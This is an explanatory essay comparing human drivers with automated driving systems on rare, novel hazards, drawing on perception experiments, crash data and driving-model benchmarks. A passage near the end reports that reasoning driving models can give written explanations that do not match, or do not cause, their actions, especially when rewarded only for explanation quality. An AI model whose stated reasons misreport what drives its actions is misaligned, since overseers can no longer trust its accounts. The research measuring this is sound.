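In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that cars would remain stationary after similar collisions. By then, California's DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues cite the crash as an example of how one mishandled event can stall a whole program. Other factors also contributed to Cruise's robotaxis never returning to full service. When General Motors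 stopped funding them in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

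## How people respond to hazards they have never met

After the Cruise crash, Exponent judged that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated, but nobody has tested this with drivers. The central argument's third premise is that people respond adequately to situations that are new to them, and much of the support for it consists of judgments like this one. The premise also covers several abilities. A driver has to notice the hazard, work out what it is and choose an action in time. Ideally, the driver also learns enough from one encounter to handle the next one better. Experiments suggest that people are very good at some of these and poor at others.

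### Noticing the hazard

In a 1999 experiment, psychologists asked people to watch a video and count basketball passes. About half the viewers did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk across the scene. Psychologists call this failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else inattentional blindness, and expertise does not prevent it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. One scan contained a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla, and 83 percent of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked straight at it.

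People are also more likely to miss an unexpected object when it differs from what they are attending to. This counts against the third premise, because a strange hazard is usually unlike anything a driver is watching for. Someone scanning for cars and traffic signals may miss a bathtub more easily than a stopped car. But the gorilla posed no threat, and counting passes takes more concentration than most driving, so we can't use these experiments to estimate how often drivers miss strange obstacles.

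Crash researchers describe a related failure on the road as "looked but failed to see". Typically, a driver at a junction looks toward an approaching motorcycle, pulls out anyway and later reports having seen nothing. Attention probably explains some of these crashes, and geometry may explain others. If a vehicle of width W approaches at speed v from distance Z, its image widens at a rate of

W·v / Z²

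Seen from a junction, the image of a car 1.8 meters wide, approaching at 20 m/s from 100 meters away, grows by 0.0036 radians per second. This is just above the threshold of about 0.003 for noticing an approach. At the same distance and speed, the image of a motorcycle 0.8 meters wide grows by only 0.0016 radians per second. Its growth rate doesn't reach the threshold until the motorcycle is 73 meters away, less than four seconds from the junction.

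Human drivers also crash under trucks. The US Government Accountability Office counted an average of about 219 deaths a year in underride crashes with large trucks between 2008 and 2017, and thought the true number was higher. Nearly all of these drivers must have been steering for themselves. The count includes cars that ran into the back of a truck, and it doesn't show how many drivers were drunk, distracted or unable to see the trailer in the dark. At Williston, the truck driver had a clear view of the Tesla and still turned in front of it, possibly after looking towards the car without noticing it.

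These crashes show that people can miss a hazard they would recognize instantly if they noticed it. Trucks and motorcycles are familiar, so the crashes are not failures to cope with novelty.

Shin looked for a similar failure in AI models by giving four chatbots short written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8 percent of cases, and the best of the four did so in only 53 percent. The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenes, where models asked about the vehicle ahead still mentioned a second hazard, such as a child entering the road, 58 to 97 percent of the time.

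Testing the same case with both instructions is a sound way to tell whether a chatbot omitted a finding or was unable to give it. However, Shin built the cases from a small set of templates and relied mainly on other language models to judge the answers. A chatbot that leaves out something nobody asked for may also be following instructions. Shin replies that the people counting passes were following instructions too. The parallel is imperfect because those people did not know they had missed anything, whereas a chatbot may have detected the finding and left it out.

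The study has little bearing on driving software, because a car's detector is not instructed to report only the vehicle ahead. Nor do all chatbots share the weakness, since Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the dangerous finding in at least 83 percent of the radiology cases it received, even with narrow instructions.

### Recognizing an object at an odd angle

People do much better once they are looking at the object. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and networks the same pictures. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, both upright and turned to odd angles, without a background. For each picture, the person or network chose between two names.

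Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed immediately to interrupt further visual processing. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit.

| Viewer | Correct, upright | Correct, unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
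| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Guessing gives 50 percent on this test, so the raw scores make weak performances look better than they are. If a viewer recognizes a share k of the objects and guesses evenly on the rest, the accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1

By a rough estimate, the five vision networks recognized about a third of the objects in unusual poses. People recognized about 40 percent after a 40-millisecond glimpse and nearly all when they had time to look.

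With no limit on viewing time, people took 2 seconds on average to answer, including reading the names and pressing a key. A car at 65 mph travels 58 meters in that time. But much of the improvement in accuracy came sooner, since people who saw the picture for 150 milliseconds chose correctly 88 percent of the time. Drivers have enough time to recognize an overturned truck they see from far away, but may not if they come upon it around a bend.

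The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues selected the poses with another network, EfficientNet, which had failed on nearly half of the rotated ones. When they counted only the poses that EfficientNet had recognized, the best of the five vision networks still scored 82 percent, against nearly 100 percent for people. The objects also had no background, whereas a truck on its side in a freeway lane has many clues around it.

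Vision networks and people made different mistakes. Every network labeled a stretcher as a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognized it even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds. With so little time, people often mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline, while the networks recognized the jellyfish from its fine markings.

To compare mistakes, the researchers measured how often two viewers were right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what chance would produce:

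κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who judge pictures independently and are each right 70 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 58 percent of pictures by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they match in this way on 79 percent, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.5. Ollikka and colleagues found that the networks' mistakes matched one another significantly more than they matched people's. On the road, shared mistakes can matter as much as average accuracy, as the two collisions with the towed pickup in Phoenix showed.

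*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) suggests that people outperform networks because their brains do extra work on hard cases. People take longer to recognize an object the further it is turned from upright, whereas an ordinary vision network spends the same time on every image. Fixing this by adding rotated examples to the training data would be hard, because developers would need a very large number of photographs of objects in unusual poses.

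### Household objects, altered textures and newer models

Two older lines of research support this. In 2019, researchers at MIT and IBM released ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects placed at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Networks that had done well on the standard ImageNet photographs were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet, counting only the kinds of object found in both sets. In a 2018 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time and a standard network about 22 percent.

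Models have improved since then. By 2022, networks trained on far larger collections of pictures and captions scored above 80 percent on ObjectNet. Later work by Geirhos and colleagues found that networks were catching up with people on many kinds of distorted image, although the people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. Ollikka and colleagues argue that this time limit makes the human advantage look smaller than it is.

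The results no longer describe the strongest models, since developers have replaced all of those tested. Even in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a percentage point of people with unlimited time, so at least some models can recognize objects in unusual poses. The comparison suggests that people do this reliably while networks vary greatly, and that a high score on upright objects does not predict which networks will succeed. A car also has to recognize the object in a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, which none of these tests required of the large models.

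### Response times to a surprise

Drivers can brake for a hazard without first naming it, so recognition tests cannot measure how quickly they respond. In 2000, the human-factors researcher Marc Green proposed standard response times of about 0.7 seconds for an expected signal, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion into the road.

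Response time depends on the situation as well as the driver, which fixed values like these don't reflect. On real roads, it is also often unclear when to start measuring. If a car on a side road fails to yield, the driver on the main road may have seen it long before there was any reason to react. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), from researchers at Waymo, measures response time from the first surprising evidence, which is the first observation that violates what the driver expected another road user to do. The driver then accumulates evidence until it is strong enough to trigger a response.

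Suppose a driver starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the car ahead is about to brake hard, and each tenth of a second of visible closing multiplies those odds by 4. If the driver brakes once the odds reach 9 to 1, the decision takes 0.7 seconds. A driver who has already seen a queue ahead, and so starts at odds of 1 to 9, needs 0.4 seconds. If the gap closes more slowly and each tenth of a second multiplies the odds by 1.5, the first driver needs 2.3 seconds.

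Waymo's researchers tested the idea on 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a large US study of everyday driving. They measured the ramp-up time, from the first surprising sign of braking until the image of the car ahead was growing by 0.05 radians per second. The best-fitting line was

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

with both times in seconds. The line also predicted the averages from four simulator experiments fairly well, explaining 62 percent of the variation between them.

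The longest response times in the table below come from a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) reports how drivers responded when an oncoming car suddenly steered toward their lane.

| Situation | Response time |
|---|---|
| Expected signal (standard value) | about 0.7 s |
| Unexpected brake lights (standard value) | 1.25 s |
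| Sudden intrusion (standard value) | 1.5 s |
| Car 1.3 seconds ahead brakes at 0.60 g (simulator average) | 1.04 s |
| Car 2.5 seconds ahead brakes at 0.55 g (simulator average) | 3.16 s |
| Oncoming car steers toward the driver's lane (simulator) | 3.5 to 4.5 s |

The longer times are partly due to distance. When the car ahead is farther away, the danger takes longer to become visible, but the driver also has more time to deal with it. In the Leeds experiment, timing started as soon as the other car began to turn, when it was still far off. Even a response time of 3.16 seconds would have let the driver at Williston stop, as he may have had up to 10.4 seconds.

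All of these hazards were unexpected but familiar. Every experienced driver knows that cars brake, pull out and occasionally cross the center line, so only the timing was a surprise. The experiments therefore don't show how much longer someone would take to react to a wall across the road or a bathtub in the lane. Under the surprise model, unfamiliarity could have two opposite effects. A driver who considers an event almost impossible needs more evidence before acting on it, but a strange object directly ahead can provide strong evidence all at once, whatever it turns out to be.

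### Choosing what to do

In the Leeds experiment, the outcome also depended on whether drivers had an obvious way out. Johnson and colleagues varied the angle at which the oncoming car crossed the center line but kept the time available the same. When the car cut across steeply, it left a gap behind it, and most drivers escaped by steering toward the opposite lane. When it drifted only partly into their lane, they typically steered toward the shoulder. At an angle in between, it headed straight for them, neither side was clearly safe, and most drivers crashed.

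*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer model that reproduces this pattern. The simulated driver predicts many possible paths for the other car and picks the action with the best expected outcome. It also starts by assuming that other drivers follow the rules, so it tends to expect the oncoming car to return to its own lane. Because the possible paths are spread across the whole road, no escape looks safe enough until it is too late.

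At the middle angle, the model crashed in about 82 percent of runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in about 52 percent. If the model is right, people struggle partly because they have limited time to think and partly because they can't be sure what the other driver will do. A faster computer could do better on the first problem, but software would also face the second.

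About 21 people drove each version, in a simulator that posed no physical danger. Four of the seven people who wrote the paper on the model work for Waymo, which benefits from evidence that human drivers have limits. But the finding that drivers crash when they have no clear escape path counts against the third premise, and the researchers did not compare these drivers with Waymo's cars.

The driving models in Fail2Drive failed at a wall across the road, even though the safe response was simple. Few attentive drivers would probably continue into a brick wall at full speed, although nobody has tested this. People seem to slow down by default at strange obstacles while they find out more, which works when there is time to stop but doesn't help against an oncoming car that keeps coming.

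### Learning from one encounter

People often respond better to a hazard after meeting it once, as drivers did in experiments reviewed by Johnson and colleagues. Schumann and colleagues tested their model on data from a Canadian simulator experiment in which 52 drivers each faced several conflicts with another car turning right on red into their path. They kept only each driver's first response because response times and collision rates changed so much between repetitions.

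These changes probably reflect both learning and suspicion. A driver who has just had a car pull out in a simulator will watch the next one closely, but that vigilance may not last through months of uneventful commuting. The experiments described here did not retest the drivers months later.

The evidence from object recognition is clearer. Ollikka and colleagues avoided showing the same person an object in more than one pose during the timed test, because seeing it once makes it much easier to recognize from other angles. People therefore learn something general about an object from a single view. The driving model PlanT 2.0, by contrast, could not handle familiar roadwork without the cones.

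However, one encounter with a surprise does not make people better at noticing surprises in general. In a 2010 follow-up to the gorilla experiment, people who knew to look for the gorilla still missed other unexpected events in a similar video.

People may learn more from a single case than automated vehicles do, but the lesson stays mostly with the driver who learned it. Someone who narrowly avoids a bathtub in the road can do little to teach millions of other drivers, whereas a company can update its whole fleet.

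### Learning to drive in 20 hours

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has often argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while automated systems trained on vastly more driving still mishandle some scenes. On this view, people learn more efficiently because they have an internal model of how the world works and can foresee the result of an action, such as driving off a cliff, without trying it.

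Twenty hours is a low estimate of how long people need to learn to drive. California requires drivers under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised practice, including 10 at night. Newly licensed drivers also crash much more often than experienced ones, especially in their first months of driving alone. After 20 hours, a learner may be able to control a car and follow the ordinary rules, but is still far from being a good driver.

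A more basic objection is that the 20 hours are only the last part of the training. A 16-year-old who has been awake for 15 hours a day has spent about 88,000 hours seeing, moving and handling objects:

16 × 365 × 15 ≈ 88,000 hours

Practice behind the wheel adds about 0.02 percent to a learner's earlier experience. Before the first lesson, the learner already knows that hitting solid things hurts, that a person who walks behind a truck still exists, and that a raised hand means stop. Many learners have also spent years as passengers and pedestrians. Comparing them with a network that starts from random numbers is unfair, because the network begins with none of this knowledge.

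LeCun's side can accept all of this and still have an argument. Hardly any of those 88,000 hours involved driving, so the learner must be transferring knowledge from walking, playing and watching to a new task, and the dispute is about that ability. If people handle strange road scenes by using their general knowledge of the world, more recordings of driving may be a poor substitute for it.

The earlier long-tail example, in which a car met an odd situation every 10,000 miles on average, strengthens this reply. A learner who covers 500 miles in 20 hours would have only about a 5 percent chance of meeting one. Someone who then drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years would meet about 60, nearly all of different kinds, so almost every one would be new to the driver, however many hours of practice they had. Most people drive for a lifetime without a serious crash, so either they must handle most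 of these situations well enough or the situations must be less dangerous than they look.

The reply is therefore sound, but it is about transfer, and the figure of 20 hours adds little to it. A fairer experiment would give a model with broad knowledge of images, language and physical events 20 hours of driving, test it on the same roads as a new driver, and count the crashes of both.

### Which driver to compare with

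The result of any comparison with people depends heavily on which people are chosen. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes simulated conflicts in which another road user causes the danger and Waymo's car has to respond. The car is compared with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober, alert driver who is already looking at the hazard. The model's response times are fitted to people who had their eyes on the road.

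Waymo can make the benchmark stricter or more lenient by changing the model driver's response time, much like choosing faster or slower people for the comparison. It gives the model driver more time to respond in conflicts with other vehicles than in conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists, so its cars face a stricter test where a collision would do the most harm. At 40 mph, a driver who takes 0.3 seconds longer to respond travels another 5 meters before braking.

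Real drivers often do worse than this benchmark. To prepare the sample of rear-end conflicts for the response-time formula, the researchers examined 60 crashes and near-crashes. They excluded 14 because the driver was looking away, one because the driver was drowsy, and five because the driver did not respond at all. If any of those five drivers were looking at the road without seeing the hazard, the benchmark omits one of the main ways attentive people fail.

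The central argument is that people can cope with scenes where the software fails, so the fair comparison is with an attentive driver who does not know what is coming. A driver who hits a sofa while reading a message is not evidence either way, because the same driver would have hit a stopped car. But the benchmark must include the failures that attentive people have, such as inattentional blindness and slow responses to gradual hazards. Someone who watches a crash video afterwards is not a fair substitute, because they know where to look.

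The average driver is the right comparison for the separate question of whether replacing ordinary drivers with driverless cars would reduce crashes. Driverless cars could fail in strange scenes that any alert person would handle and still crash less often overall than ordinary drivers, because such scenes are rarer than distraction.

A person supervising automation should not serve as the human benchmark, because at Level 2 that person is part of the system being judged. The inattention of the drivers at Williston and Delray Beach reflects the effects of supervising a car that usually drives itself as much as it reflects human ability. The fair test of driver assistance is whether the car and its supervisor together do better than the same person driving without it.

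## Whether more data, simulation and reasoning models close the gap

Cars in a fleet can pool their driving data. Together they could in principle encounter every kind of unusual situation, which no single driver does, and each kind would be a problem only the first time. How well this can work depends on how many kinds the fleet has not yet encountered.

### Estimating what is still missing

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a company has logged 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and 400 of the events are the only ones of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next unusual event will be of a kind not yet in the log is

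events of kinds seen once ÷ all events = 400 ÷ 10,000 = 4%

Of the 10,000 events in the log, 400 are the only one of their kind, so 4 percent are new compared with the rest of the log. The next event will be compared with 10,000 events instead of 9,999, so its chance of being new is also about 4 percent.

The estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same mix of roads and weather as the log, so a company opening a service in its first snowy city should expect more surprises than estimated. The result also depends on how finely events are sorted, because treating every layout of cones as a separate kind would produce many more kinds seen only once.

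In the earlier example of 10,000 equally rare kinds, driving ten times as many miles captured nearly all of them. New kinds keep appearing for much longer if some are far rarer than others. Suppose the number of kinds seen, K, grows with the square root of the number of logged events, N, as K = 8√N. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is then the slope of that curve, 4/√N.

| Logged events | Kinds seen | Chance that the next event is of a new kind |
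|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 4% |
| 40,000 | 1,600 | 2% |
| 160,000 | 3,200 | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 80,000 | 0.04% |

If the number of kinds of road scene a system has seen grows with the square root of its data, halving the chance that the next scene is a new kind takes four times the data, and cutting that chance to a hundredth takes 10,000 times as much. The square root is an assumption, and no operator appears to have published the counts that would show how the number of kinds grows on real roads.

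The estimate also counts novelty, not harm. A new kind of event may be a parade float that any car would stop behind. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning*, study navigation for robots among pedestrians, and they separate rarity from difficulty by writing a model's average error as

R = Σ p(z) · r(z)

where p(z) is how often a pattern z occurs and r(z) is the model's average error on it. Suppose a car fails in 5 percent of events of new kinds and 1 percent of the others. If 4 percent of events are new, it fails in 1.16 percent of all events, and about five in six of these failures involve kinds already in the log. Collecting four times the data to halve the share of new events would lower the total only to 1.08 percent. Halving the failure rate on known kinds would lower it to 0.68 percent. New kinds would deserve more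 attention if failures in them were much more likely to kill someone.

### Fleet data and the selection of rare cases

Most recordings show ordinary driving, so developers have to search for the useful parts. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs. Automatic rules looked for events such as an animal on the road or a person in uniform directing traffic, using labels that Waymo's software had already attached to objects, maps and movements. Google's Gemini model also searched for certain rare objects. This left 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that, leaving 0.03 percent of the original logs, or about one mile in 3,000.

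At that rate, 1,000 hours of randomly chosen driving would include less than 20 minutes of rare events. Developers can raise that share as far as they like by selecting which driving to include in the training data. Tesla described a similar approach in 2021, in which customers' cars uploaded clips after triggers such as conflicting camera and radar readings. The search is also getting cheaper. Guillen-Perez estimates that running his search system on a consumer graphics card costs about 97 percent less than using cloud services.

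More data clearly helps at first. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports training the same small driving model on different amounts of data. The model proposed six paths for each scene, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was, on average, from the path the recorded car took over the next six seconds. The error was 1.016 meters with 100,000 clips, 0.880 meters with 500,000 and 0.874 meters with 2 million, so the last fourfold increase in data reduced it by less than 1 percent.

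This is weak evidence that adding data stops helping. The researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model given 2 million clips was trained on each one less often. In a separate comparison, a model with 14 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, had 11 percent lower error. The test set also covered driving in general, and averaging over it can hide large gains on rare events.

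A more basic objection is that searches using rules based on existing labels tend to miss objects the software failed to label. Xia and colleagues argue that a fixed list of difficult situations depends on knowing in advance what will be difficult. They look instead for unusual combinations of objects and movement, and separately for cases where their model's planned path was far from the recorded one. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a related method that picks clips where the model's own ranking of possible paths disagrees with the scores from the researchers' reward. Both methods can find problems nobody listed, but only among events a camera has recorded.

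### Generated scenes

Developers can also use world models to create scenes that no car has recorded. A world model here is a network that predicts the next frames of a video from the earlier frames and, in many versions, from the car's actions. Developers can feed the predictions back into the model to generate a whole drive. *UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance, points out that such models can learn from unlabeled video.

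In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive video. Waymo's model produces matching camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control a scene by describing it in text, rearranging the road and traffic, or changing what the car does. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant. Its cars may never have recorded either, but Genie 3 was trained on a much wider range of video than any fleet collects.

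Waymo presented these scenes as examples and did not publish a measurement of how much they improve its driving. Research models provide better evidence. For example, the weak model that Theodoridis and colleagues trained on edited recordings learned to brake for hazards. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that practice in simulation improved a small driving model's closed-loop performance by 48.9 percent. The figure is the company's own, and because it is a relative gain, it doesn't show how often the model still fails.

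Simulated scenes are least reliable when a rare event requires an unusual maneuver. NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator rebuilds recorded drives in 3D and renders the view from wherever the car goes. In the *Alpamayo-R1* tests, the images became unreliable when the car strayed too far from the recorded route, so the researchers excluded any event more than 4 meters from it. Swerving around a fallen load could easily take a car that far off the route.

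A world model can generate the missing view, but may get it wrong. If it has learned how floodwater looks but not how deep water stops a car, it could show a car driving safely through a flood, and a model trained on that scene would learn that doing so is safe. Developers also have to know the right response. A simulator can detect a collision automatically, but it can't check whether the car obeyed an officer's gesture unless they have specified what the gesture requires.

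Generating synthetic scenes also prepares a car for fewer kinds of rare event than the number of scenes suggests. Ten thousand versions of an elephant on a freeway may make a car very good at handling elephants, but they count as one kind of event in a Good-Turing estimate, and someone had to think of that event before it could be generated.

### Driving models that reason in language

The third approach is to try to handle a new scene by having a model reason about what it means. Alpamayo-R1 takes camera images and the car's recent motion as input. A network pretrained on images and text writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, for example that it should move right because construction barriers block part of the lane. A second network then produces a path based on both the explanation and the images. NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 clips with written explanations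 that link something visible to a driving decision.

Proponents of reasoning models hope that a model trained on text about tow trucks will predict that a towed vehicle follows the truck, whichever way it faces. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that rare cases require models that can reason about cause and effect, especially in situations outside their training experience.

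NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in January 2026. It intended carmakers to train smaller models to copy Alpamayo's behavior and run those in their cars. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) names the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car due to use Alpamayo, for Level 2 driver assistance. The later Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters. Alpamayo 2 Edge, released in November 2026, has about 2 billion and is meant to run in the car.

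### Results on long-tail tests

Waymo released 4,021 of its selected rare scenes as a public test, the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving. A model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a simple direction such as "go left", and plans a path for the next five seconds. Human experts rated three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, subtracting two points for a major fault, such as a near miss, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking.

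A planned path earns the full rating s of an expert-rated path if it stays close enough to it. Otherwise its score falls to

s · 0.1^(e − 1)

where e is the distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed. For a car at 11 m/s or more, the planned position three seconds ahead may be 1 meter off to the side or 4 meters off along the road. A position 1.25 meters to the side of a path rated 10 would earn 5.6 points. The model gets the best result from the three rated paths, averaged over two moments, and never less than 4.

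Xu and colleagues list these results from outside teams:

| Model | Writes out reasoning in language | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |

Poutine, the highest-scoring model, reasons in language, but the other two models that reason in language score no higher than UniPlan. Poutine was also trained on different data, and its developers used this score as the reward in training, which may have improved the score more than the driving. The scores in the table span less than half a point, which is less than a quarter of what the experts subtract for one major fault.

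The test is open-loop, so the car never carries out the plan and the test doesn't show how the model would handle the consequences of a mistake. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the cost of simulating realistic sensor data.

*Alpamayo-R1* compares its reasoning model with one trained on the same clips without the explanations, in a closed-loop test of 75 difficult 20-second scenes.

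| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the car left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Average distance between these events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| Average distance between events, counting only encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The reasoning model stayed on the road in roughly four or five more of the 75 scenes. The difference in close encounters is about one scene, which could easily be chance, and the last row shows practically no change. Other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test could not show whether they would have made room for it or had to brake.

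For Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA reports a closed-loop score of 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 reconstructed scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5. The ranges overlap, so the improvement is probable but not certain. On an open-loop test of 1,434 difficult samples, the error hardly changed, falling from 0.916 to 0.911 meters. NVIDIA explains that open-loop tests can mislead because other cars keep moving as they did in the recording, so a plan to change lanes gets no penalty even if it would force a car in the next lane to brake.

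These results suggest that reasoning in language helps somewhat, but none shows a large drop in failures. SimLingo's performance also fell sharply on Fail2Drive's altered routes, despite its language pretraining.

### Whether the stated reasons match the actions

A written explanation is useful for safety only if it corresponds to what the car does. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a simple check in which a program extracts the maneuver from the text, such as slowing down, and compares it with the planned path. The table shows that how closely the two matched depended on what the researchers rewarded in a second stage of training.

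| Training | Quality of reasoning (0 to 5) | Share of matches | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Reward for good reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Reward for good reasoning, matching and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded the model only for the quality of its explanations, the explanations improved but matched its driving less often. Adding a reward for matching corrected much of this problem. The program that checks for matches counts any explanation it can't interpret as a mismatch, so the true share of matches may be somewhat higher.

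*Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the explanation easier to check by having the model fill in fixed fields, such as critical objects and free lanes. A set of rules then tests whether the chosen action fits those entries. On 574 test samples, the reasoning was consistent in 97.2 percent of cases, but the planned action was correct in only 80.1 percent. If both figures cover the same samples, at least 17 percent of the plans were wrong even though they fitted their stated reasons.

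Consistency also doesn't prove that the reason produced the action. To create their training examples, Yang and colleagues had a larger model choose the action and then write a justification for it. They then moved the justification ahead of the action and trained the driving model on the reordered examples. This reduces contradictions, but it could also teach a model to write plausible reasons for whatever it was going to do. A better test would change the reason and check whether the path changes too. If deleting a sentence about a pedestrian doesn't change the path, the sentence probably had little influence. The earlier finding that Alpamayo models often mentioned an inserted pedestrian and still planned to drive on also suggests that stated reasons may have little influence on the path.

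### Whether the models are fast enough

On a powerful workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path, including 70 milliseconds to write its explanation. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 meters in the full 99 milliseconds, about 2 of them while the model writes the explanation. This is far less than the distance a car travels while a human driver reacts.

But Alpamayo-R1's explanation is only about 40 tokens long, or about 30 words. Generating ten times as much text at the same rate would take about 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel 19 meters. The model has time for a sentence or two but not for the long deliberation chatbots use on hard problems. It also used only two front cameras in these tests.

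Computers in cars are slower than workstation graphics cards. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page says Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to run on the company's in-car computer. That is above the limit of about 100 milliseconds that *Alpamayo-R1* describes as typical for real-time driving, though a car covers only a small part of its stopping distance in that time.

To save time, Alpamayo 2 Edge writes an explanation only for complex scenes. Yang and colleagues use a small separate network to judge from the images whether a scene is complex. In simple scenes the system decides immediately, which cuts average processing time by 17 percent compared with reasoning about every scene. But the small network may misjudge a strange scene as simple, a difficulty that detectors of unfamiliar scenes share. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open road, for example, the system could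 decide without reasoning. Yang and colleagues penalize this kind of mistake more heavily in training, but they still found that the system was less robust in poor visibility and when it had to reason about traffic signs.

### Whether the test scenes were new

A scene can be rare on the road and still be familiar to a model. Waymo's test includes some cities missing from its training scenes, and NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in regions it had kept out of training. Both tests show whether a model can cope with new places. But Waymo sorted all its scenes into the same 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists and debris, so a model can train on construction in one city and be tested on it in another.

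Pretraining makes it even harder to tell whether a scene is new to a model, as it did with the anomaly detector LARAD. Poutine, HMVLM and AutoVLA all build on Qwen2.5, a general model trained on huge amounts of text and images from outside driving, so a sofa on a freeway may not be new to them even if no driving clip shows one.

A stricter test would remove every example of one kind of situation, such as a person directing traffic, from the driving data and then test the model on that situation in a closed loop. Theodoridis and colleagues did something similar with objects, leaving some kinds out of the extra training, but they scored single plans rather than whole drives.

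### The dispute over scale

Supporters of scaling think that the approach is basically right and that the remaining failures come from too little experience. Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that safe driving without supervision needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has an extremely long tail of complexity. On this view, a large enough network trained to predict good driving in enough situations will learn the general rules that prediction requires. Larger models and more varied data have repeatedly produced abilities that engineers once expected to build by hand. General pretraining has also improved results on pictures of strange objects, which fits that pattern.

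Critics think current methods lack something that more examples will not supply. Yann LeCun wants machines to have an internal world model like the one he believes people have, and argues that it should predict what matters in a scene rather than every pixel. Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, wrote in 2023 that the AI in automated cars does not understand the situation, its context or unobserved factors as a person would. The officer hidden by traffic is one such factor.

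Many researchers take a middle position, that recorded driving alone is not enough but learning from data can still help. *Alpamayo-R1* attributes failures in rare scenes to both sparse training examples and limited causal understanding. *UniUGP* attributes them to limited knowledge of the world and weak modeling of how scenes change, and proposes a single model that writes its reasoning, plans a path and generates video of what will happen next. Both papers try to supply the missing understanding through training.

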